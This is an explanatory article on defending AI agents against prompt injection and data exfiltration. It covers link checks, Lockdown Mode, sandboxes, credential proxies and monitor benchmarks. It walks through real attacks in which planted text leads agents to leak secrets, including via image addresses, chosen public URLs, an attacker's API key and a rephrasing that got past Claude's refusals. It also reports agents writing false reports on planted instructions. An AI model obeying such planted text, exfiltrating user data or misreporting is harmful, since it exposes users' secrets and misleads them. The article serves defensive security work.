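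EchoLeak passes the integrity test because an ordinary email could contain an image whose address happened to include the same data, and the reference agent would then make the same request. The attack changed the content of an action that the plan already allowed. If the plan produced only text, requesting an image would be a new action, and EchoLeak would fail this test too.

A fixed plan like CaMeL's would therefore have stopped EchoLeak only with a policy restricting the data in the image's address. Another of Dongol's examples has the same problem, where planted text makes a quarantined model copy private notes into an answer that the plan was going to send anyway.

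A system can also pass both tests and still be unsafe. Dongol therefore defines relative robustness, which requires that the system pass the integrity test and that the reference agent reproduce a leak and the accompanying actions in the same pair of runs. The table gives the results for three cases.

| Case | Secrecy | Integrity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill tells a banking agent to make an extra payment | Passes | Fails | Fails |
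| EchoLeak | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A support agent accepts a stranger as a verified customer | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the support case, a model decides whether an email contains the customer's credential. Planted text makes the model accept an email without the credential. The case passes the secrecy test because the reference agent also reveals whether a guessed credential is right. It passes the integrity test because a genuine customer would receive the same reply. But one planted email works for every customer, while an email to the reference agent can match only one credential.

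Dongol found a real example in recorded answers from Tensor Trust, a game in which players write prompts that protect an access code. One 18-character input got past 43 of the 77 suitable defences that players had tried it on. Ordinary code that compares the entered credential with the stored one would prevent this.

### Revoking tools after an untrusted read

Dongol proves that an agent passes the secrecy test if the monitor permanently revokes every tool that planted text could make the agent call, as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The companion paper extends this result to integrity and robustness. For EchoLeak, the monitor would block image requests once Copilot had read the email. Letting the agent read the email and then a secret before revoking the tools is unsafe, because the model may act on the planted text before the tools are revoked.

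The proof covers any such plan and any wording of the attack, but it assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call and that the secrets do not affect when the model obeys. The test does not measure whether the agent is still useful. Even a monitor that blocked everything would pass, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tools.

The secrecy test can also accept a much larger disclosure than intended. If the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guess at a secret is correct, then for any two secrets there is a guess that distinguishes them, so a real agent that sends the entire secret would pass. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this example by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without knowledge of the secrets.

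Dongol checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, but they apply to the models rather than to Copilot. The EchoLeak model omits the detector, the link filter and retrieval from many documents. The general theorem also assumes that displaying a reply has no effect the attacker can observe, such as loading an image. Copilot would satisfy this assumption only if the browser's image requests also went through the monitor.

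## OpenAI's link check and Lockdown Mode

Copilot's image rule checked only the host in an address, so private data could be sent out in the rest of the address. OpenAI's link check for ChatGPT compares the complete address with a record of addresses that were already public. If there is no match, ChatGPT fetches the address only if the user approves. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, removes or limits most of the tools that could contact an outside server. Neither measure depends on a model recognising an attack. Under the link check, an agent can still leak a small amount of information by choosing which public address to open.

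### An address that carries data

To fetch a page, an agent has to send the website the page's full address, and websites commonly log these requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address on an attacker's site that ends in a field for "something private". If planted text gets the model to fill in the field and request the address, the attacker can read the value in the site's log, whatever the site sends back. As with Copilot's images, the user may never notice the request.

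OpenAI uses the link check as a backup for when the model fails to refuse an attack. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks OpenAI knows of that try to send out a user's secrets fail because safety training makes the model refuse. But some succeed. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that used an email about a company restructuring. The email claimed that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system, and the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees.

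### How the link check works

OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. It has four steps:

1. A crawler explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the record.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT fetches it.
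4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another way or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The check also covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature for longer investigations.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that ChatGPT also seems to accept any address the user has typed into the chat, which is reasonable because the model did not compose it. The blog's author reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December, but the author found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained it publicly on 28 January 2026.

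### Exact addresses and trusted domains

Suppose an agent holds a random 128-bit key. The crawler recorded addresses before the conversation and without access to the key, so its record does not depend on the key. If planted text makes the model write the key into an address, that address will almost certainly be new, and the check will not find it in the record. Encoding the key does not help the attacker, because the encoded key also produces a new address.

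OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. For example, somebody may already have published an address containing the user's name. But the model cannot have built that address from a secret it read after the address was published.

A list of trusted domains checks only the domain in an address, so the rest of the address can carry data. If each character can take 64 values, it carries 6 bits, and 22 characters are enough for the whole key. The key can reach an attacker if the trusted site forwards requests. Requiring the whole address to match exactly would have blocked the one that EchoLeak used.

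OpenAI gives redirects as one reason not to rely on trusted domains. Another is that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, which could train people to click through warnings. The link check has this problem too, because the crawler cannot have recorded every harmless address. If a user approves an unverified address that contains a secret, the request reveals the whole secret at once.

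### The leak that remains

The model cannot have built a recorded address from the user's secret, but the secret can still affect which recorded address the model opens. Suppose an attacker publishes 10,000 pages, one for each possible four-digit code, and the crawler records them all. If planted text makes the agent open the page for the user's code, that one request reveals the code. Embrace The Red describes a leak of this kind and reports that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it.

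A choice among N addresses can convey at most log₂ N bits, so k fetches can convey at most

k × log₂ N bits.

Here N counts only addresses whose requests the attacker can observe and tell apart. The table shows the limit for three values of N.

| Addresses available to the attacker | Bits per fetch | Fetches needed for a 128-bit key | Bits revealed by five fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.2 | 25 | 25.8 |
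| 1,024 | 10 | 13 | 50 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 7 | 100 |

With 1,024 addresses, each fetch conveys 10 bits, so leaking the whole 128-bit key takes 13 fetches. A cap of five fetches limits the loss to about 50 bits. The attacker would still have to search 2⁷⁸ possible keys, which is impractical.

Fifty bits are enough to leak many other secrets. A 16-digit payment card number has 15 free digits, because the last is a checksum, so it contains at most 49.8 bits and just fits into five fetches. The cap also has to apply across conversations. If it resets with each new chat, three chats are enough to leak the 128-bit key.

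An attacker can increase N by publishing more pages, but each doubling of N adds only one bit per fetch. Going from 10 bits per fetch to 20 requires a total of about a million recorded pages. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the model makes no mistakes. If it chose the right page 95% of the time, it would get all 13 choices right in only about half of its attempts.

Embrace The Red suggests the agent should not visit the same address twice in a session, or should use a stored copy the second time. This would help most against an attacker with few pages. An attacker who had 36 pages and couldn't tell the order in which requests were sent could learn at most 36 bits, because each page would reveal only whether the agent had visited it. With 1,024 pages, a ban on repeats would barely change the number of fetches needed to leak the key.

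### Budgets for outgoing data

Messages can leak data through similar choices, even when they go to approved recipients and contain no recognisable secret. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that limits how much hidden information an agent can send. The paper assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send but does not control the monitor.

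The monitor gives each destination a budget in bits, which refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden data a message could carry, and the monitor deducts that amount. When the budget runs out, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the budget starts at C bits and refills at r bits an hour, the hidden leak over t hours is at most

C + rt,

provided that the scanner never underestimates. With a budget of 50 bits and a refill of 10 bits an hour, a 128-bit key would take at least 7.8 hours to leave. An attacker who could read messages at several approved destinations would have several budgets to use.

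The monitor also reduces the number of choices available by rewriting equivalent forms of a message into one standard form. When removing a variation would make the output useless, the monitor instead rounds the variation to one of B permitted values, which leaves at most log₂ B bits, or 3 bits for eight values.

Metere measured the remaining leak by comparing each hidden bit X with the bit Y that a receiver recovered. The measure is their mutual information,

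I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

which is 0 if the recovered bit reveals nothing about the original and 1 if it always reveals it. In the default setting, the monitor enforced only changes that preserve a message's visible content, along with a block on obvious credentials, and logged everything else. This reduced the leak across the text tests by an average of 60.2%. With every stage enforced, the reduction was 100%, but stricter enforcement can also delay, alter or block legitimate messages.

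The 100% applies only to the methods that Metere tested, with 20 trials for each. Metere designed both the defence and the attacks, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would perform against an outsider who had studied it. Metere also accepts that one bit can always leak through the agent's choice of whether to send a message, much as a monitor's denial can reveal that a file exists.

This monitor checks the content of messages but not which web address the agent chooses. A similar budget could cover links by counting log₂ N bits for each fetch, and the cap of five fetches is a simple version of this. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, also limits such leaks with budgets, rate limits and fixed output formats, but does not claim to eliminate them.

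### What Lockdown Mode removes

Lockdown Mode prevents browsing from leaking data through links by not contacting outside websites. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. The setting is optional. OpenAI designed it for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it.

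OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the product's help page, listed these restrictions in December 2026:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT cannot retrieve them from the web and may not display them in ordinary answers |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Disabled |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot give it network access |
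| File downloads for data analysis | Disabled |
| Connected apps, personal and self-serve business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | Administrators decide |

Users can still upload files and generate images. The mode does not change ChatGPT's memory or whether OpenAI may use conversations for training.

OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic because software disables the tools regardless of what the model has read. No text can make the model use a disabled tool, so the second factor in the two-factor formula is zero for that tool. ChatGPT can still browse by reading stored copies of pages, without sending live requests outside OpenAI's network. An attacker therefore learns nothing from which page the agent opens, as long as opening a stored copy does not trigger a new fetch.

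Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its controls do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. The link check supports his reading, since the agent can still choose among public addresses and the user can still approve a bad link.

### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

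Planted instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. OpenAI also says that Lockdown Mode does not guarantee that data will not leak, and names connected apps as one remaining risk.

In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app, because some work depends on them. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. For example, a comment that outsiders might see can leak private data, while a note that only trusted colleagues can read is no use to an attacker. OpenAI rates actions that only read from trusted apps as less risky, although they can give the model more secrets to leak. The protection therefore depends partly on how well an administrator knows each app's sharing settings.

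A user can also turn the mode off for a single chat. An attacker who controls part of an answer could try to persuade the user to do this, for example by claiming the task needs live browsing.

Some leaks have used routes that OpenAI's restrictions did not cover. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that the security company Check Point found one in the window where ChatGPT previews web pages it has written. In an older desktop app, once a user started chatting with a customised version of ChatGPT made by an attacker, the flaw could send the user's messages to the attacker without a click. Like EchoLeak, this was a case of incomplete mediation. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked.

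Check Point had earlier found another flaw that let a single malicious prompt leak messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed it on 20 February and that there was no evidence of malicious use. OpenAI had described the link check publicly three weeks before the fix, so the check either did not cover that route or failed to stop the leak.

Lockdown Mode also has no effect on the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings.

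## Coding agents behind a network allow-list

Lockdown Mode protects ChatGPT by removing tools, and a chat assistant can still work without them. A coding agent has to run commands, and a single command can read files, start other programs and open network connections, so the name of the tool reveals little about what a call will do. Developers have therefore moved enforcement to the operating system and the network, where limits apply to any program the agent runs. Anthropic did this for its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. That same month, an outside researcher showed that data could leave another Anthropic product through a permitted host, Anthropic's own, because the rule didn't restrict which account received the data.

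### What a shell command can do

A coding agent typically has tools for reading and editing files and for running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes command execution as the broadest of these powers. An unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets or install software with the user's privileges.

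A monitor that inspects the text of each command, as Progent inspects a tool's arguments, can miss what the command does when it runs. A rule might allow only the command that runs a project's tests, but the test program loads the project's own files, and an attacker may have written one of them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a command has started another program, a check inside the agent's software cannot observe or control what that program does. Writing a file can also cause code to run, because computers execute some configuration files automatically.

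Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope, a system that checks agents' tool calls. A model predicts which files and commands a task needs, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Software then fixes these permissions and gives each sub-agent only its share. A sub-agent that runs tests cannot edit source code, so instructions in the test output cannot make it do so. Agents carried out the planted action in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three other arrangements. They completed about as many repairs with CapScope as without it.

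The result concerns harmful actions in general, and Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not protect confidentiality. CapScope does not restrict search commands to the permitted folders, and an allowed test command can still run an attacker's code. They conclude that a coding agent also needs a sandbox.

### The Claude Code sandbox

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for the shell commands that Claude Code runs on a user's machine. Its limits also bind every program that a command starts. It has two parts:

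- File isolation lets commands write only to the project's folder and a few other places.
- Network isolation removes the command's direct route to the internet. Traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the requested host with an allow-list. The list starts empty, and by default Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new host.

Network isolation and file isolation depend on each other. Without network isolation, an agent that follows planted text could send out any private key it can read. Without file isolation, it could alter a startup script, which a program outside the sandbox would later run with full network access. Anthropic also blocks sandboxed commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, even inside the project's folder. This addresses Anderson's requirement that a monitored program be unable to alter the check.

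Reading is much less restricted. By default, commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, so the network rule is the main protection against exfiltration.

Anderson's first requirement, that the check must always be invoked, is harder to meet. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the sandbox's host list does not limit them. Local connectors and some helper programs run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, although an administrator can forbid this. To put everything behind one boundary, a developer has to run Claude Code itself in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

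A check can also start too late. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project's folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command that an attacker had put there. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed.

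### Fewer permission prompts

Claude Code originally relied on people to approve its commands. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were presumably harmless.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, not how many leaks the sandbox prevented, and Anthropic's staff may work differently from its customers. The sandbox improves security because its boundary applies even when nobody is paying attention.

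In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. By contrast, about 0.1% of single attempts succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

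The two figures are not directly comparable, and Anthropic does not name the model in the exercise. A large gap is still unsurprising, because the instruction in the exercise came from the user, whom the model is trained to follow. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have prevented the exfiltration.

### The right host and the wrong account

Claude's chat product can also run code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. In 2025, Anthropic gave that code network access. The default setting permitted only a short list of hosts, mostly sites where programmers download software. The list also included the host for Anthropic's API.

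Johann Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red in October 2025, shows how data could leave through that host. Planted text in a document led Claude to upload private data to Anthropic's file service using the attacker's access key. In the demonstration, a file containing one of the user's earlier conversations then appeared in the attacker's Anthropic account. A single upload could carry 30 megabytes, whereas choosing among public web addresses leaks only a few bits at a time.

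The upload complied with the network rule because it went to a listed host. This host stored the data where the attacker could collect it, whereas the Microsoft relay in EchoLeak passed the data on.

| Request | Rule that names the host | Rule that names host and account |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to Anthropic with the user's credentials | Allowed | Allowed |
| Upload to Anthropic with the attacker's key | Allowed | Blocked |
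| Upload to the attacker's own server | Blocked | Blocked |

Matching the complete web address, as OpenAI's link check does, would not have helped either, because all customers upload to the same address and the key that identifies the account is in another part of the request.

Refusal delayed the attack but did not prevent it. The first attempt worked. Claude then refused repeatedly, apparently because it treated the visible key as suspicious, but Rehberger eventually found wording that it accepted.

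Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying the flaw was a model safety issue and outside the scope of its programme for security flaws. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that the company changed its position after Rehberger published. On 30 October, it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and attributed the closure to a mistake in its process. Its documentation already warned of exfiltration, but advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

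The flaw was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user chooses. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same leak in Cowork. Hidden text in a document made Claude upload a loan estimate from the user's folder, without any request for approval. The main demonstration used a Claude Haiku model, but Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, also leaked data in a second scenario.

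### Binding requests to an account

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported on 16 January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic later said that a proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects those with an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch another address, because the server could then act as a relay.

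Rehberger had proposed a similar restriction in October, limiting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account. Anthropic describes the fix for Cowork, but it is unclear whether the chat product received the same one.

Anthropic's servers could not easily have made this check, because an upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks the same as any other upload by the attacker. The evidence that the request came from a user's session is available only inside the virtual machine. But a proxy inside the machine is more exposed to the code it restricts. Anthropic says that two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would survive an agent taking full control of the machine. Those two operate outside the machine's own operating system, so the new proxy is probably not one of them.

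An account rule also requires more inspection than a host rule. A proxy can check the host without decrypting traffic, because the program making the connection gives it the host's name. The account key is normally encrypted with the rest of the request, so the proxy has to decrypt each request to check it. Claude Code's standard proxy does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that code could therefore misstate its destination and reach a host outside the list, and that allowing a broad host such as GitHub can open a route for exfiltration. Organisations can install a stricter proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

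Anthropic now describes an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the host offers. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under security restrictions, used a list of 205 domains adapted from the default list for Claude Code's web version. A reviewer would have to check whether an outsider could open an account at each domain and receive data through it.

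Anthropic had already applied a narrower rule to one service. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy handles all traffic for git, the system programmers use to share code. The proxy checks the session's credential and where the code is going, so the agent can send changes only to the branch the user has configured. Anthropic announced this proxy five days before Rehberger reported that Anthropic's own file service lacked such a check.

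### Secrets that the agent never holds

The git proxy also keeps the user's real access token outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for other services too:

1. The agent sends a request without the credential.
2. A proxy outside the agent's environment checks whether the destination is permitted.
3. The proxy adds the credential and forwards the request.

Let K be the credential, V everything the agent can read, and O everything it sends. If V contains no information about K, then O cannot contain any either, because the agent computes O from V. In the measure of mutual information that Metere used,

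I(K;O) = 0.

This holds however the agent encodes or splits its messages, so there is no need to search outgoing data for K. If a proxy had held the token in the web-page example, an agent that followed the planted line would have had no token to send.

The argument holds only if the agent cannot reach the proxy's memory and no service repeats the credential in a reply. It covers only the credential itself. An agent compromised by prompt injection can still ask the proxy to use the credential, for example to delete a project, so the proxy needs rules about which requests it will complete. The method also cannot protect information that the agent must read to do its work, such as source code or the loan estimate in Cowork. It would not have stopped Rehberger's attack either, because the attacker supplied the key.

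Anthropic lets users who run Claude Code locally mask a credential. Sandboxed commands get a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value when a request goes to a permitted host. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar design for its agent sandboxes.

Some of Claude Code's defaults weaken the protection. Claude Code masks only the credentials that the user has listed. Unless the user names the hosts that may receive a credential, the proxy will insert the real value into requests to every host on the allow-list. An attacker who could read requests at any of those hosts could obtain the credential. When a user asks Claude Code to mask only part of a file and the search pattern finds no match, it leaves the file readable by default. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would block access to the file instead.

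### What NVIDIA's red team found

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports six months of tests by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Most of the agents it tested were assistants that people reach through a workplace chat. The exploitable ones typically had the same four failures:

| Failure | Recommended control |
|---|---|
| People could use an agent that held somebody else's credentials | Restrict who may use the agent, and match its permissions to the person asking |
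| The agent's tools could run arbitrary code | Avoid command tools where possible, and isolate the rest |
| Nothing limited outgoing connections | Deny all connections by default, and list only the endpoints the task needs |
| Secrets were readable in plain text | Keep secrets in a separate manager, and issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions |

Many of these agents were prompted to avoid dangerous actions, and some had a second model to review their commands. The red team regularly defeated both defences. Agents often complied when the testers claimed to be administrators or to be debugging the system. A reviewing model tends to accept commands that run tests or install packages because developers use them constantly, but an attacker who controls the input can use these commands to run almost anything.

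Network limits made the attacks slower and less reliable. Without a direct connection to the agent's computer, the testers had to do everything by persuading the agent, which sometimes started refusing. They could still extract secrets by gradually leading the agent to display them in the chat. Keeping the secrets out of the agent's environment prevents this kind of leak, but an allow-list cannot, because an attacker who can read the agent's replies does not need an outbound connection.

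These findings are useful as a list of common mistakes, but they don't show how common each one is. NVIDIA doesn't report the number of agents or any success rates, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own.

In its earlier guidance, NVIDIA also advised companies to require separate approval for every exception to the isolation rules, and not to rely on one approval for many later uses. Claude Code's ordinary prompt does not meet this standard, because a "yes" allows connections to the host for the rest of the session. In a newer automatic mode, each approval covers a single command, but a classifier usually gives the approval.

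### Testing the isolation

In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems from environments meant to isolate them, so developers need to verify isolation before they rely on it. *Permission Denied* tests each sandbox before the agent starts, checking that every restriction blocks what it should and withstands attempts to bypass it, and that permitted operations still work.

Claude Code needs a similar check for the simpler reason that its sandbox may not be running. The sandbox is off by default. Even after a user turns it on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless the user has chosen to make that a fatal error. Anthropic recommends having Claude run a few test commands that the sandbox should block. Commands the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so they would not test it.

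Tests of this kind would not have exposed the flaw in Cowork, because the upload went to an allowed host. A tester would have had to try that host with a second account to find the flaw.

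## A side-by-side test of prompt defences and four monitors

Researchers tested the defences described so far with different tasks, models and attacks, so the published results cannot show which works best. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran prompt defences and reference monitors on the same 13 tasks with the same two models. Behind the strictest of four monitors, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the attacker achieved the goal in only 1.3% and 7.7%. On the larger model, combining marked text with a detector let no attacks through, although the study used only fixed attacks.

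### How the test counts attacks

The agent has 12 tools. Five read web pages, files, emails, file lists or a database, and the planted instructions arrive through these. The other seven send email, post data to the web, write files, delete files, change a configuration, run shell commands, or set a control value on industrial equipment. Only some of the attacks try to exfiltrate data, for example by having the agent email a secret to the attacker, so the overall rates describe harmful actions in general.

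A program called the oracle decides whether an attack has succeeded. It converts the arguments of each executed call to a standard form and checks whether the user's request authorised the call. The oracle works independently of the defences, and a blocked call does not count as a success. The researchers separately counted the calls the model proposed.

Each defence faced 156 attacks per model, or 12 per task, and 78 runs without an attack. The models were the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which are far weaker than current commercial models. Two of the researchers labelled 200 attack runs by hand, and each agreed with the automatic count of proposals in at least 96% of them.

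### Spotlighting and the detector

The weakest prompt defence was a warning in the system prompt. The next added spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions. The simplest puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking, which Aljumaily and colleagues used, replaces every space with a marker, so "send the file" becomes "send^the^file". The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to take instructions from marked text.

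Datamarking makes it harder for an attacker to pretend that the untrusted text has ended, because the marks run throughout the text. The model still has to act on the marks, so spotlighting is still a model-side defence. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, spotlighting reduced attack success on GPT models from over 50% to below 2% in its inventors' tests with fixed attacks, but later failed against adaptive ones.

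Marking also makes the prompt longer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for email that inserts a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. The markers roughly double the number of tokens in the marked text, which is usually a small part of the prompt.

The strongest prompt defence combined spotlighting with a detector. The detector was the agent's own model prompted to classify text, so the smaller agent also had a weaker detector.

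### Four monitors

Suppose that Ana asks her agent to email a summary to Ben, and planted text tells it to write to Dora. The four monitors differ in how closely they examine the call:

- The tool allow-list checks only which tool the agent is using. If email is permitted, the agent can write to Dora.
- The simple argument check also examines the recipient, but an attacker can write Dora's address in a form that the check misreads.
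- The hardened argument check handles more of these alternative forms.
- The strictest monitor grants only the permissions that Ana's task needs, such as sending an email to Ben. It also has a rule about the flow of confidential data. In their advice for industrial agents, Aljumaily and colleagues recommend "no outbound channel after confidential reads".

The table shows how often each model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attacker's goal was carried out.

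| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: carried out | 7B: proposed | 7B: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument check | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument check | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
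| Strictest monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Strictest monitor, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models tried to follow the attacker's instructions about as often with the monitors as without them. The monitors affected the second factor in the two-factor formula, the chance that a proposed call goes through. The strictest monitor let through about 2% of the smaller model's harmful proposals and 9% of the larger model's.

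These low rates result partly from the test's design. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest monitor's permissions are identical to the oracle's list of authorised actions. The monitor therefore had a perfect policy for most of the attacks, which a company writing its own rules would not have. The test is more informative about which attacks remain possible under such a policy and how much less protection a worse policy provides.

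The detector's result on the larger model is the best evidence here for a model-based defence. The detector examined the incoming text, so it could also stop attacks that used permitted calls. But zero successes in 156 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and nobody revised the attacks to fool the detector. Attacks revised in this way have defeated commercial detectors. On the smaller model, the same defence let 10% of attacks through.

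### Ten attempts

Aljumaily and colleagues used the success rates for each task to estimate what an attacker could achieve in ten independent attempts with the best of the fixed attack types:

| Defence | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 91% | 85% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 84% | 60% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 38% | 0% |
| Hardened argument check | 23% | 23% |
| Strictest monitor | 8% | 8% |

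The estimates are imprecise because there are only 13 tasks. For the smaller model with spotlighting and a detector, the 95% interval runs from 15% to 61%.

With the strictest monitor in place, the attacker's estimated success rate against the smaller model rose from 4% after one attempt to 7% after three and 8% after ten. Only one of the 13 tasks was open to attack, so further attempts could not raise the average above 1/13, or 7.7%.

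### Different ways to write the same call

An attacker can often write a forbidden argument in a form that looks permitted. In a web address, for example, anything before an @ sign is a user name, so `company.example@attacker.example` goes to the attacker's site. A check that only looks for the company's name would accept it. Other tricks include adding a second recipient to a list, using a file path that leads out of the permitted folder, and attaching a second command to a permitted one.

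Aljumaily and colleagues tested each monitor on 33 variants that would achieve the attacker's goal if they ran:

| Monitor | Variants admitted |
|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | 27 |
| Simple argument check | 18 |
| Hardened argument check | 6 |
| Strictest monitor | 1 |

The hardened check let through a third as many variants as the simple one, yet the two performed almost identically with the real models. The models did not vary the form of the attacker's call, so there were no variants for the extra checks to block. A developer who tested only with fixed attacks might conclude that hardening was unnecessary.

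The researchers simulated an attacker who tried different variants in campaigns of up to 25 attempts. The attacker achieved its goal in 84.6% of campaigns against the simple check and 30.8% against the hardened one. The monitors in this comparison were real code, but the researchers simulated the model's willingness to obey. They also chose the variants, so an outside attacker might find others that get past the strictest monitor.

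### A false report in a permitted file

All 14 attacks that got past the strictest monitor with the real models involved the same task. The user had asked for a report on the pressure in some equipment, and the planted text told the agent to write something false. The user had authorised writing the report, and the monitor could check the tool and the file but not whether the report was true.

The larger model wrote the false report in all 12 attacks on this task, and the smaller one did so in two. The 7.7% therefore depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the strength of the monitor. If two of the 13 tasks had been like this one, the larger model's rate could have been 15%. The oracle also counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases.

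A permitted action can also leak data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only somebody who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

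A monitor can address this kind of leak by tracking those contents, as FIDES does with labels. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which files and data each new file was made from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block calls, the share of runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

The false pressure report is harder to prevent this way. A monitor could block any report written after the agent reads untrusted text, but the agent may need that text to write the report.

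### The effect on ordinary tasks

When there was no attack, the larger model completed between 95% and 100% of tasks, whichever defence it had. The smaller model completed 50% with no defence, 37% with spotlighting and a detector, and 71% with the strictest monitor.

A monitor can improve task completion because a weak model makes harmful mistakes even without an attacker. The smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of its undefended runs. The strictest monitor blocked all of these actions, and the model could carry on with the task. Completion improved by 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 35. The interval is wide because there were only 78 runs per defence.

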